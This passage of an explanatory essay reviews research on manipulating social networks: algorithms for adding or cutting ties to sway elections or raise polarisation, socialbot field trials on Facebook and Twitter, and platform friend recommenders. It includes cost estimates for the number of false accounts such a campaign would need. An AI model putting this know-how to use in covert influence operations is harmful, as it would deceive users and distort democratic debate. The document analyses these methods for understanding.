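Two ties can also be worth more together than apart. Suppose the town's tenants want news of the hospital campaign to reach the shopkeepers, and the only possible route is through a chess club that has no ties to either group. A tie from the club to the shopkeepers achieves nothing until somebody also connects the tenants to the club, so a greedy algorithm would give that tie no value. Cuts can also depend on each other. If news travels by two separate routes, cutting one may barely slow it, and stopping it requires cutting both.

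Some versions of the problem escape this difficulty, as the same reasoning about open and blocked ties shows.

| What the manipulator chooses | Does the 63% guarantee hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People to start with, in the cascade model or with random thresholds | Yes | Their audiences overlap |
| People to start with, with fixed thresholds | No | Several contacts may be needed at once |
| New ties from people who already have the message | Yes, in the cascade model | Each tie works like a chance of an extra starter |
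| New ties anywhere | No | One new tie may be useless without another |
| Ties to cut, with random thresholds | Yes, for the number of people kept from the message | The proof gives each person only one open route |
| Ties to cut, in the cascade model | No | News can take another route |

In *Election Manipulation on Social Networks* (2019), Castiglioni, Gatti and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method for adding or removing a limited number of ties in the cascade model can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result. They also studied elections in which voters score each candidate and vote for the one with the highest score. News articles spread through the network and raise or lower the scores. The manipulator cannot change the articles or who first shares them, but can add or remove ties to increase a favoured candidate's margin of victory.

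This problem is hard even when the manipulator can change any number of ties, except in a two-candidate election where everyone who starts spreading news sends the same single article. In that case, the manipulator's best strategy is to add every possible tie if the article helps the favoured candidate, and to remove all ties if it hurts them.

This simple rule fails when there is a third candidate. Suppose the article praises that candidate. It helps the favoured candidate if it wins over a rival's supporters, but does harm if it wins over the favoured candidate's own. A tie that carries the article to the rival's supporters may also carry it on to the favoured candidate's, so the manipulator has to weigh the ties in combination. Castiglioni and colleagues showed that even knowing the best changes for an almost identical network doesn't make the problem easy.

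Their main result is less reassuring than their description of it as "positive for democracy" suggests, because hardness proofs describe the worst case. Such proofs construct networks that encode a difficult puzzle to show that no fast method succeeds on every network. A real town's friendships were not designed that way. In a close race, thousands of sets of ties may also produce a win, and the manipulator needs only one.

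Results for fixed thresholds are similar. The worst case is also hopeless, but *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) reports simulations in which choosing starters by a simple rule based on the network's communities achieved around 80% of the best possible spread, compared with about 50% for choosing them at random. When thresholds were very high, though, a few starters achieved little however they were chosen.

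Castiglioni and colleagues showed that a large class of popular algorithms can fail badly at the related task of choosing which people to start with, even on very simple networks, such as those where nobody has more than two ties. This happens when the manipulator's budget is too small to reach some voters, which is likely in any real election. A manipulator can probably find changes that help, but may be unable to tell how much better the best changes would be.

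### Opinions that move by degrees

In these models people either take up a message or don't. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, lets opinions shift gradually. Each person i has a fixed private opinion s, a number from 0 to 1, and an expressed opinion z. They repeatedly reset z to an average of their private opinion and their contacts' expressed opinions:

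z_i = (s_i + Σ w_ij z_j) / (1 + Σ w_ij)

Here w_ij is the strength of the tie between i and j, and the sums run over i's contacts. The opinions eventually settle at

z = (I + L)^-1 s

where I is the identity matrix. L, the network's Laplacian, has each person's total tie strength on its diagonal and minus the strength of each tie elsewhere.

If two people with private opinions 1 and 0 have no tie, they express exactly those opinions. If they share a tie of strength 1, their expressed opinions satisfy z_1 = (1 + z_2)/2 and z_2 = (0 + z_1)/2, so they settle at 2/3 and 1/3. *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis, 2017) defines polarisation as the sum of everyone's squared distance from the average opinion. Here the tie reduces it from 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to 1/36 + 1/36 = 1/18.

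Their average is still one half, and this holds for networks of any size. Rearranging the formula for z_i gives

z_i − s_i = Σ w_ij (z_j − z_i)

which says that each person's total shift equals the sum of the pulls from their contacts. A two-way tie pulls one person up exactly as hard as it pulls the other down. When we add up the shifts of everyone in the network, the two pulls on every tie cancel, so the total shift is zero. In this model, rewiring can bring people together or drive them apart, but it cannot convert a population to one side.

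The result depends on two-way ties and on everyone giving their private opinion the same weight. Changing either assumption moves the average:

| Two people with private opinions 1 and 0 | Expressed opinions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No tie | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Two-way tie | 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.5 |
| The second follows the first, but not the reverse | 1 and 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Two-way tie, and the first gives their private opinion double weight | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.6 |

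Ties on X are normally one-way, so a manipulator could move the average opinion there by getting more people to follow one side. On a network of mutual friendships, they could do it by introducing stubborn people on one side to flexible people on the other.

Changing ties can change the outcome of a vote even when the average opinion stays the same. Suppose three of the town's councillors have private opinions of 1, 0.4 and 0.4 about keeping the hospital, and each votes to keep it if their expressed opinion is above 0.5. With no ties, they vote two to one against keeping it. If the first two are connected, their expressed opinions move to 0.8 and 0.6, and the vote is two to one in favour, although the average is 0.6 in both cases. The manipulator has raised the second councillor's opinion above the threshold by lowering the first's, which was high enough to stay above it. Cutting the tie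 would reverse the outcome.

*Adversarial attacks on voter model dynamics in complex networks* (2021) found that very small changes to the strength of ties could distort the outcome in models where people hold yes-or-no opinions and copy their contacts. This was true on both artificial and real networks, and larger and denser networks were more vulnerable. The paper describes such changes as hard to detect, which would suit a platform owner, who can adjust how often one person sees another without adding or removing any ties. But the people in these models copy a random contact's opinion, so they are far easier to sway than people with convictions of their own.

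### Dividing people on purpose

A manipulator may want discord more than victory for one side. Musco and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly solve the opposite problem, reducing division, in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. For a given total strength of ties, it can find the network that minimises the sum of polarisation and disagreement. Disagreement here means the squared gap between the opinions of the two people on each tie, multiplied by the tie's strength and added up over the network. On a network of Reddit users who discussed politics, the best design cut this sum by a factor of about 60,000.

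That figure is less impressive than it sounds. *Network disruption* (Chen and Rácz, 2020) used the same Reddit data and measured a starting polarisation of 0.07 across 556 people. The typical user was only about 0.01 from the average on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was little division to remove. The design behind the figure also rebuilds the whole network, which only a platform owner could attempt, and it assumes that people would accept all their new contacts.

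The mathematics also makes it simple to work out how to divide people. The formula of Musco and colleagues implies that strengthening any tie lowers the sum of polarisation and disagreement or leaves it unchanged. Weakening any tie does the reverse, so a manipulator who wants a higher total only needs to cut ties. But the model assumes that people always move towards their contacts, so it can't represent contacts who irritate people into moving away, like the furious members whom the recommender in the hospital story pushed at newcomers.

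A recommender could also divide people unintentionally. Musco and colleagues imagine three people with opinions 0, 0 and 1, and a recommender that can add one tie. Connecting the two who agree causes no disagreement and leaves polarisation at 0.667. Connecting two who differ cuts polarisation to 0.222 but creates disagreement of 0.111. A company that wanted to minimise disagreement among its users would choose the first tie. Chitra and Musco have used a repeated version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model to study filter bubbles, in which people see mostly views like their own.

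Chen and Rácz asked how much damage an adversary could do by taking over accounts. Their adversary changes the private opinions of k accounts but does not change any ties. They proved that the adversary's best choice is always an extreme opinion, 0 or 1, and that polarisation can rise by at most 3k. They then ran a greedy algorithm on two real networks, with the adversary controlling 20 accounts, about 3.6% of each network.

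| Network | People | Ties | Polarisation before and after | Disagreement before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users discussing the 2013 Delhi election | 548 | 3,638 | 0.29 → 2.34 | 0.48 → 2.12 |
| Reddit users discussing politics | 556 | 8,969 | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.09 → 1.14 |

The increases are large in relative terms, but they start from very small values. On Twitter, the typical distance from the average opinion rose from about 0.02 to about 0.07. The totals also include the 20 captured accounts, so part of the increase is their own extremism. Still, a simpler adversary did nearly as well by capturing the accounts closest to the average opinion, which requires no knowledge of the ties.

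The greedy algorithm has no guarantee here. Chen and Rácz show why using an example of two connected people who both start with opinions of one half. Moving one to an extreme raises polarisation by 1/72, and then moving the other to the opposite extreme raises it by a further 3/72. The second move adds three times as much as the first, so an adversary who judges accounts one at a time can miss the best pair.

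Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, derive an upper limit on the disagreement an adversary can cause by shifting people's private opinions. If everyone starts with the same opinion and the squares of the shifts add up to at most R², disagreement cannot exceed R²/4 on any network. This part of their work is theoretical and uses no data.

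The ceiling exists because ties pull people together but are also where disagreement occurs. Two people with private opinions 1 and 0 and a tie of strength w end up 1/(1 + 2w) apart, so their disagreement is w/(1 + 2w)². That is 0.069 for a weak tie of 0.1, 0.125 for a tie of 0.5, and 0.041 for a strong tie of 5. A weak tie leaves them far apart but with little contact, while a strong tie brings them close to agreement. The peak of 0.125 equals the ceiling, since the adversary has moved each person half a point and R² is 0.5.

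Gaitonde and colleagues found that the networks most vulnerable to an adversary trying to increase the sum of polarisation and disagreement are those that nearly split into two groups with few ties between them. They also considered people who form opinions on one network and disagree on another, for example by reading strangers online and then arguing with colleagues. The adversary usually gains from this, because the ties along which people disagree no longer bring their opinions closer. A platform owner could create this mismatch by rewiring the online network while people's offline ties stayed the same.

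### How much of the network a manipulator has to know

The greedy algorithm needs a complete map of the network and an estimate of how strongly each person influences each contact. A platform owner has much of this information, but an outside operator has only fragments, and mapping a network is expensive. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, cite an estimate that surveying the social networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take more than eight months.

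They argue that a campaign seldom needs a map of the network to choose whom to start with, because people with many contacts are easy to reach by chance. Suppose one person has ties to a great many others who have no other ties, and a message passes along each tie half the time. Starting with the person in the centre reaches about half the network. A single person chosen at random will almost certainly be at the edge, and starting there reaches about a quarter. With six random starters, the chance that at least one passes the message to the centre is 1 − (1/2)^6, or 98%, so six random people do almost as well as the best one.

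In the published version of their paper (2025), Akbarpour and colleagues prove that in the cascade model, over a broad range of random networks, either a few more random starters beat the best possible choice of starters or even the best choice doesn't spread far. In simulations on real village networks in India, using a more complex model, 11 random starters did nearly as well as 10 central ones.

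Field experiments seem to contradict this. In *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2017), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues asked villagers in the Indian state of Haryana who would be good at spreading news. Across 521 villages, the team gave information about monthly immunisation camps either to these nominees or to people chosen in other ways, including at random. In the villages where nominees received it, 22% more children were vaccinated each month. In their earlier trial in 213 villages in Karnataka, news of a chance to get a free phone or money also spread more widely from nominees than from random people. Villagers seemed to know who was central just from how often they heard gossip about each person.

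Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, tested an even simpler method on 24,702 people in 176 villages in Honduras. They picked households at random and gave 22 months of health education to a randomly chosen friend of each household. Because of the friendship paradox, this tends to find well-connected people without mapping the network. The method was clearly more efficient than random choice for 34 of 117 measures of health knowledge, attitudes and practices, and for these it needed 7.4% fewer households on average to achieve the same result. After they adjusted for missed visits, the advantage covered 93 measures but shrank to about 3%.

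The experiments and the theory are mostly compatible. The experiments show that well-chosen people spread a message better than the same number of random people. Akbarpour and colleagues ask how many extra random people would make up the difference, and a saving of 3% or 7% suggests that a few are often enough. For an operator with cheap accounts, contacting more people will usually cost less than mapping the network.

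This conclusion reverses when people act only after several of their contacts have acted, as Akbarpour and colleagues acknowledge. Scattered random starters then perform badly because they cannot reinforce one another. Joining a risky protest probably depends on such reinforcement more than hearing about a vaccination camp does. But choosing the most popular people may not help either. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, analysed a trial of health practices among 5,773 people in 32 Honduran villages and ran simulations. Targeting well-connected people worked less well where ties were concentrated on a few people, especially for behaviour that needs reinforcement. The followers of these people had few ties to one another, so few others could encourage them.

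Akbarpour and colleagues also note that stopping a spread can require knowing who is central. A rumour started with randomly chosen people will probably reach someone popular by chance, but cutting ties at random will probably miss the few that connect two communities. An operator who wants to keep the tenants and shopkeepers apart therefore needs better information than one who wants to spread a rumour among them.

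Even a platform owner's map of who connects with whom has gaps, such as friendships that exist only offline. *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error* (2024) shows that a few missing ties can badly distort a forecast of how a message will spread. If a missing tie takes the message outside the area where the forecaster expects it to go, the message starts spreading among people it had not yet reached, and the forecast underestimates its reach by more with every step. A manipulator might therefore choose sensible ties to change and still be unable to predict the result.

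### Programs that learn which ties to change

A program can also learn from experience which ties to change, but with no proof that its choices are near the best. McKee and colleagues trained a planner this way, and it worked on real players, but in a game about sharing money, not politics. Recent work on opinions, such as *Rewiring the Majority*, still relies on simulated voters.

Such a program has to learn by practising on real people or, as in McKee's case, on simulated people modelled on records of real ones. A platform owner can get such records from its recommender, which already logs whether people accept each suggestion. An outside operator sees only the responses to its own invitations, and would have to send a great many to learn as much.

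## Will people accept or drop ties when an outsider prompts them?

An outside operator that knows which ties to change still needs people to change them. Since 2011, researchers have tested how willing people are by approaching real users from false accounts on Facebook and Twitter (now X) and counting the responses. Most of these trials measured whether people would connect to the false account. Very few measured whether the account could get real people to connect to each other, even though those ties would remain after the account was deleted.

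### The first bots

In the 2011 Socialbots contest, three bots with different styles each persuaded between 20% and 24% of the 500 targets to follow them. The bot posing as James M. Titus won with 701 points, against 183 and 170 for its rivals, because it drew more mentions, which earned three points each, while a follow earned one. Titus had 107 followers among the targets, compared with 99 for the runner-up and 119 for the bot that came last.

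Hwang and colleagues also include the winning team's description of an attempt to expose Titus. The third-placed team launched a second account, which warned the targets that Titus was behaving like a bot. Some then asked Titus whether it was a bot, and each question earned Titus's team three more points.

Facebook was a harder test, since people mostly used it to keep up with friends and family. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 false profiles there for eight weeks in 2011 (*The Socialbot Network*). The profiles sent 8,570 friend requests, and people accepted 3,055, or 36%.

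The bots sent requests in two rounds. The first went to 5,053 people chosen at random, and 19.3% accepted. Profiles with women's names and pictures were accepted more often (22.3%) than profiles with men's (15.9%). The second went to 3,517 friends of those who had accepted, and 54.6% of these friends accepted. Acceptance rose with the number of mutual friends, to as much as 80%. The two rounds add up to 2,897 acceptances, slightly fewer than the total the paper reports.

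The rise in acceptance from 19.3% to 54.6% probably overstates the effect of having a mutual friend. Everyone in the second round was a friend of someone who had just accepted a stranger, and may well have been similarly careless. People with many friends were also more likely to accept, and friends of friends tend to have many friends.

Each acceptance gave the bots information as well as a tie. The people who accepted had more than a million friends between them, and the bots could now see details that many of those friends hid from strangers. The share of these friends whose birth dates the bots could see rose from 4.5% before the trial to 53.8% afterwards. An operator who starts with only fragments of a network can therefore learn more of it by making friends, although Facebook's privacy settings have changed since 2011.

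### What the 43% measured

After the contest, Hwang and two others founded the Pacific Social Architecting Corporation, or PacSocial, to find out whether bots could introduce people to each other. They divided 2,700 Twitter users into nine groups of 300 and watched them for 33 days without bots. For the next 21 days, one bot in each group chatted, reposted messages and suggested that one user might like another.

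PacSocial reported a 43% increase, but news outlets disagreed about what had increased. *Twitter bots create social links*, CIOL's reprint of a *Technology Review* article, describes it as a rise in follows within the target groups. The Daily Dot said that having a bot repost a user's message could raise that user's follower count by 43%.

The first description is right. Mitter, Wagner and Strohmaier (2013) obtained PacSocial's data and explain in *Understanding The Impact Of Socialbot Attacks In Online Social Networks* that the 43% was the approximate rise in new ties among the targets within each group. PacSocial's own claim was more modest than the headlines: it reported that each bot connected "only a relatively small portion" of its group (quoted by Lebkowsky in *Bots can shape social interaction*).

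Mitter and colleagues then checked whether the two users in each new tie had already been in direct contact. If they had not, the team looked for a third party that had linked or recommended them.

| What came before the new tie | Ties a day before the bots | Ties a day with the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact between the two users | 2.12 | 2.71 |
| Another human target | 1.49 | 1.81 |
| A bot | 0 | 0.33 |
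| Both a bot and a human target | 0 | 0.29 |
| Nothing visible in the data | 1.88 | 2.48 |
| Total across all nine groups | 5.49 | 7.62 |

The 2,700 users made about 160 new ties over the 21 days. About seven followed a bot's suggestion alone and another six followed both a bot and a human, so the bots had a visible part in 8% of the new ties. Ties with no visible prompt also became more common, which the bots' suggestions can't explain. Mitter and colleagues found no evidence that the bots had caused the jump. They suspected outside events, and could not see which accounts Twitter was recommending.

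The design could not show whether the bots caused the rise, because every group received a bot at the same time. If users were busier during those three weeks, the result would look the same. The Daily Dot reports that ties in one group rose by 355%. If the 43% is a plain average of the nine groups, that group accounts for 39 of the 43 points, and the other eight rose by only about 4% on average.

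The bots stayed active after the experiment officially ended, and over the longer period they had some visible part in about one new tie a day, or 23% of new ties between users who had not been in direct contact. Introductions may need time to work, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a proper control group.

### People answer their own side

Later trials tested whether politics affects the response. In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues created eight human-looking accounts that supported either the Democrats or the Republicans. The accounts followed 842 randomly assigned Twitter users who had reposted Fox News or MSNBC, and the team recorded who followed back.

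Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account that shared their party. The gap was 9.3 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 14% and 5%. Democrats and Republicans behaved alike, and how strongly the account showed its partisanship made no clear difference. The researchers had planned to follow 6,000 users over 14 days, but Twitter blocked the accounts from following more people after two days.

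People might have followed back accounts that shared their party because they wanted agreeable posts, or because they wanted to connect with someone like themselves. Mosleh, Martel and Rand (2024) ran another trial in early 2023 to separate these motives, reported in *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media*. They used six accounts, half of them obviously bots, to follow 3,013 users. For the human-looking accounts, sharing the user's party rather than opposing it raised the follow-back rate by 17.9 percentage points. For the obvious bots, the increase was only 4.7 points, although people in a pretest had expected both kinds of account to post equally useful material.

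So an account that is recognisably a bot loses most of the benefit of pretending to be on someone's side. In Shirado and Christakis's cooperation game, labelling the bots did not make their offers to cut ties less effective, but those offers were about ties to other people, whereas the Twitter accounts asked for ties to themselves.

Some users also blocked accounts from the opposing party, which prevents any later tie and hides each account's posts from the other. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar trials, with about 2,000 and 4,000 users, that recorded who blocked the trial accounts. In the first trial, users were 12 times as likely to block an account from the opposing party as one from their own. In the second, they were about four times as likely to block an opposing account as a neutral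 one. The reported gaps imply that 6% to 9% of users blocked an opposing account, about as many as the 5% who had followed back an opposing account in 2021.

In the first trial, Democrats blocked Republican accounts 26 times as often as Democratic ones, while Republicans blocked Democratic accounts about three times as often as Republican ones. The second trial found a much smaller difference between the parties. A survey experiment with 606 people found no clear difference when the profiles had not posted anything. Martel and colleagues conclude that Democrats were probably reacting to what the Republican accounts had shared. In the survey, a key reason people gave for blocking was not wanting to see the account's posts.

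These habits make it easier to add ties within a political camp than between camps. But information gerrymandering works by exposing one party's supporters to the other's, which requires the cross-party ties that people refuse or block. A false account can avoid this problem by lying about its party, but an honest person trying to bring two camps together can't. The researchers recorded only what users did to the false accounts, so the trials do not show whether irritating people with fake opponents makes them block real ones.

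### Asking people to follow somebody else

An operator can also use its accounts to promote ties to other accounts. *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Askari, Chhabra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 28,457 American Twitter users for two weeks in early 2023. Two of the study's three groups could receive replies from one of 28 bots, and the third was the control. When someone in the first two groups posted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle, GPT-2, an early language model, wrote a relevant reply. The bot added a link to a reputable news outlet and a suggestion to follow the outlet's account.

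The bots sent 28,211 replies. Users who received at least one later followed about 0.7 more news accounts than comparable users in the control group. The effect was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and only just reached statistical significance. It was estimated from the 11,254 users for whom Twitter supplied complete enough lists of followed accounts, minus those whose lists had changed implausibly. The difference was not significant when the team compared everyone assigned to receive replies, whether or not a bot had replied to them, with everyone in the control group. The clearest gains were among people who already posted about politics.

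Ro'ee Levy's trial on Facebook, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021, had clearer results. Levy offered participants subscriptions to conservative or liberal news outlets, chosen at random. Enough people accepted that the offers changed which news sites participants visited. Those who saw more news from the other side became less hostile to the opposing party, but their political opinions did not change. The participants knew they were in a study and that a researcher was making the offer, which probably helps explain why they accepted it more readily than people took a stranger's advice beneath a post about baseball.

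In a more recent trial, advertising did not change whom users followed. Kurek, Ashkinaze and colleagues, in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, used advertisements on X to reach 28,582 users who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. The advertisements urged them, in either neutral or persuasive wording, to follow a health institution or a health influencer instead.

### Asking people to let go

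People rarely unfollow anybody without prompting. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak tracked about 900,000 followers of some 5,000 Twitter accounts that spread health misinformation. Over six months, only 0.52% of the ties ended each month, which would be about 6% a year, so an operator who relied on ties ending without prompting would have to wait a long time. People were 31% more likely to unfollow accounts that did not spread misinformation.

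Payment can speed up unfollowing. Rathje and colleagues paid Twitter users to unfollow highly partisan influencers. Their paper, *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, includes two field experiments with 494 and 1,133 participants. Feelings towards the opposing party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. Participants were also more satisfied with their feeds and did not use the platform less.

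Participants were paid only a few dollars, and nearly half chose not to refollow the accounts after the study ended, according to *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?*, an article by Van Bavel, one of the researchers. Those who stayed away were still less hostile 11 months later. This comparison is weaker evidence, because people who chose to stay away may have been calmer to begin with.

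Paying 100,000 people a few dollars each would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which a state or a large party could easily afford. But these participants had signed up for a study, and they were dropping influencers, not friends, which many seem to have been glad of an excuse to do. An operator trying to divide people would want them to unfollow moderates or leave a group they belonged to, and would have to explain the payment. No trial has tested whether people would accept payment under those conditions.

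### How many accounts would it take?

In the Facebook trial, 102 bots won 3,055 ties in eight weeks, or about 30 each. At that rate, a campaign would need roughly 3,300 accounts to win 100,000 ties in the same time. That rate already accounts for the 20 profiles that Facebook blocked during the trial, but the estimate holds only if the platform does not notice an operation more than 30 times as large.

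The Twitter trials had different results. For the two trials by Mosleh and colleagues, the estimates below assume that every target shared the account's declared party. Counting follows from opponents would be misleading, because an operator would pretend to agree with its targets.

| Trial | Ties per account | Accounts needed for 100,000 ties | Tie to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boshmaf and colleagues, Facebook, 2011 | 30 in eight weeks | 3,300 | A false account |
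| Mosleh and colleagues, Twitter, 2021 paper | About 15 in two days, before Twitter stopped them | 6,800 | A false account |
| Mosleh and colleagues, Twitter, 2023 trial | At least 90 in two weeks | 1,100 or fewer | A false account |
| PacSocial, Twitter, 2011 | About 4 in eight weeks, at most | 26,000 or more | Another real person |

The last row generously assumes that the bots caused every tie they visibly helped to form, and that they kept up the same rate for eight weeks. Even so, connecting real people to each other takes about eight times as many accounts as it took for bots to befriend them on Facebook. The estimate rests on only 13 ties, so the true figure could be very different.

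A hundred thousand ties to false accounts would also be too few to change many people's networks much. The median user in the 2023 trial already followed 403 accounts, so one more would add only a quarter of a percent. It would take about 45 false accounts to make up a tenth of that user's list, so 100,000 ties would cover only about 2,200 people. That is far too few to affect a national election directly, but it could include most of the active members of a city's political groups, such as the tenants' and shopkeepers' associations in the hospital story.

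### From 2011 to 2026

People's willingness to connect with strangers changed less between 2011 and 2023 than might be expected. About a fifth of Facebook users accepted a random stranger in 2011, and at least 18% of politically active Twitter users followed back a human-looking account from their own party in 2023. The platforms and the people differ too much for an exact comparison. Only 192 of PacSocial's 2,700 targets followed a bot, but there is no sign in these trials that people had learned to refuse strangers.

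Platforms became more restrictive, at least towards researchers. Twitter suspended 38 of 120 bots in 30 days in an early trial described in MIT Technology Review's *How Advanced Socialbots Have Infiltrated Twitter* (2014). It also cut short both trials by Mosleh and colleagues, and Askari and colleagues think that changes to outside access since Elon Musk bought the company may have made such experiments impossible. These limits are weaker evidence of what hostile operators can do, because they can use many more accounts than a university's six or eight and don't need an ethics board's approval.

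Users in 2026 also have much better reason to suspect that a friendly stranger is a program. The 2023 trial suggests that this suspicion would greatly reduce the advantage of claiming the same politics, provided that people can still tell which accounts are bots, which modern AI personas make harder. A follow also has less effect on what people see than it did in 2011, because feeds now contain so many posts from accounts they do not follow.

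Most of the evidence comes from politically active Americans on Twitter, and from ties that take one click to make and are easy to ignore. None of these trials invited people to join a private group or tried to make two friends fall out. Joining a group chat full of strangers is a bigger commitment than following back an account, so the rates above may overestimate how many people would join. But a person who does join sees everything the group posts.

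## How far do platforms already decide who connects with whom?

Most large social networks suggest new connections to their users every day, so a platform owner can prompt people to connect without using false accounts. A few experiments show how much these suggestions change users' networks, and one suggests that the changes can last after the algorithm is no longer in use.

### How a people recommender works

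Twitter launched its people recommender, "Who to Follow", in the summer of 2010, after a team of three engineers had started work on it that spring. By early 2013 it was creating millions of ties a day. The account by Gupta, Goel and colleagues, in *WTF* (2013), describes roughly these steps:

1. Find the user's circle. A program starts at the user, moves along randomly chosen ties from account to account, and counts where it lands. The 500 or so accounts it visits most make up the user's "circle of trust".
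2. Gather candidates. These are the accounts that members of the circle follow.
3. Score the candidates. A candidate scores highly if high-scoring members of the circle follow it, and a member scores highly for following high-scoring candidates. The program passes scores back and forth several times.
4. Predict and rank. In a newer version that Twitter was building in 2013, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to form each tie, and the service ranks the suggestions accordingly.

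Twitter's standard service for suggesting accounts to follow blended the results of about 20 methods. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) analyses a much simpler method, which picks a random account the user follows, then suggests a random account that one follows.

Suppose Nadia, a tenant in the town with the threatened hospital, follows Omar and Pat. Omar follows the mayor and one neighbour. Pat follows the mayor and three other tenants.

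| Account | How the program gets there | Chance of being suggested to Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor | Through Omar (½ × ½) or Pat (½ × ¼) | 37.5% |
| Omar's neighbour | Through Omar (½ × ½) | 25% |
| Each of Pat's three tenants | Through Pat (½ × ¼) | 12.5% |
| A shopkeeper whom neither Omar nor Pat follows | No route | 0% |

Everyone on the list already has a follower among Nadia's contacts, so the method speeds up triadic closure. The mayor comes first because more people follow the mayor. Since Nadia's contacts are mostly tenants who follow other tenants, the method also reinforces homophily, although it uses no information about anyone's opinions. It would largely keep tenants and shopkeepers apart even without a rule like the one somebody wrote for that purpose in the hospital story.

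Real recommenders use opinions and interests as well as shared connections. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) note in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* that Meta, X and LinkedIn commonly mention both shared connections and common interests when they publicly explain their recommendations.

A platform's owner decides what its ranking rewards. LinkedIn's "People You May Know" combines weighted estimates of whether a member will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept, and how much the two will then interact. When LinkedIn changes a weight, it changes who meets whom across the whole network.

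### Twitter before and after "Who to Follow"

Su and colleagues treated the 2010 launch as a natural experiment because its exact timing was largely unrelated to other events on Twitter. Users created 7.7 million ties a day in the four weeks before the launch and 9.5 million a day in the four weeks after, a rise the researchers put at 22%. The increase was 1.8 million ties a day, compared with about 55 a day for all the false profiles in the 2011 Facebook trial.

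Accounts of every size gained followers faster, but popular ones benefited most. Daily growth rose by about 50% for accounts with at least 100,000 followers and by roughly 15% for those with fewer than 10,000.

Suggestions sped up the growth of popular accounts most, partly because those accounts were growing more slowly to begin with. Su and colleagues proved that the two-step method suggests accounts roughly in proportion to their number of followers. If people accept all suggestions equally often, every account's following should grow by the same extra percentage, say 0.05% a day. Accounts with over a million followers were growing by about 0.1% a day before suggestions, and those with 100 to 1,000 by about 0.3%. An extra 0.05 percentage points would raise the growth rate of the largest accounts by half, but that of the smaller ones by only a sixth. Users also accepted suggestions of the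 most popular accounts at more than three times the average rate, according to data from 2015.

This makes majority illusions more likely, because a recommender that makes popular people more popular will amplify whatever opinions they happen to hold.

Other changes were small. The share of new ties that joined people with a contact in common rose from 72% to 75%, and the share that the other person eventually returned fell from 38% to 36%. These figures cover only the first weeks, and some of the new ties would probably have formed later anyway. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out every other cause. *Recommendation systems on social networks* (Su, 2018) describes a separate randomised experiment on "Who to Follow" that drastically changed individual users' networks.

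The effects may build up over time, because each suggested tie creates new friends of friends. In the simulations of *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions at first made the number of ties each person had more equal, but in the long run could make it much less equal. Some effects persisted after the suggestions stopped, because people kept making ties through contacts they had gained that way. The early gain in equality does not match what happened on Twitter, where popular accounts pulled ahead within weeks.

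### LinkedIn's experiments on 20 million people

LinkedIn randomly assigned members to different versions of its "People You May Know" suggestions, in two waves covering more than 4 million people in 2015 and more than 16 million in 2019. Random assignment gives better evidence of cause and effect than a before-and-after comparison. Some versions led members to form more weak ties, meaning ties to people with whom they shared few connections, while others led them to form fewer.

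A 2022 analysis in *Science* by researchers from LinkedIn and several universities compared people who had received more suggestions of moderately weak contacts (about ten mutual connections) with people who had received more suggestions of strong ones (more than 20). According to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, the first group was twice as likely to have found jobs at the contacts' companies a year after connecting. Contacts with almost no mutual connections led to fewer jobs than those with about ten.

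The researchers did not measure anything political, but the experiments show that a platform owner can change what kind of people its users meet by adjusting a ranking, and that this can affect where they work. LinkedIn's changes had these effects even though users were free to decline its suggestions.

LinkedIn did not tell members the tests were under way, according to Business Standard's *LinkedIn ran social experiments on over 20 million users for 5 years* (2022). Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, told the New York Times that some users seemed to have had better access to job opportunities than others. He thought researchers should consider such long-term consequences before doing this kind of work.

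LinkedIn replied that it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy, and had done the research "without any experimentation on members". The second claim is hard to reconcile with a study that reports millions of "experimental subjects". The privacy policy allowed the company to use personal data for research, but did not explicitly allow tests on members. The editors of *Science* said they had understood that the user agreements covered the experiments.

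Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn researcher and co-author, said that the tests had put nobody at a disadvantage in finding a job, which is hard to believe if one version of the suggestions worked twice as well as another. Sinan Aral of MIT, another co-author, argued more convincingly that an experiment lets a company find out what works and then give it to everyone. But when the report appeared, the study had not led LinkedIn to change "People You May Know", although the company had used the findings in other features. Even without the tests, LinkedIn would have been affecting people's careers, since every ranking favours some contacts over others.

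The LinkedIn tests were covert but had no political aim, so they were not structural manipulation. A company could use the same method to vary how often its users met supporters of another party, provided it could guess the users' politics.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A feed algorithm can also recommend people, since readers may follow strangers whose posts it shows them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested those effects without the company's help.

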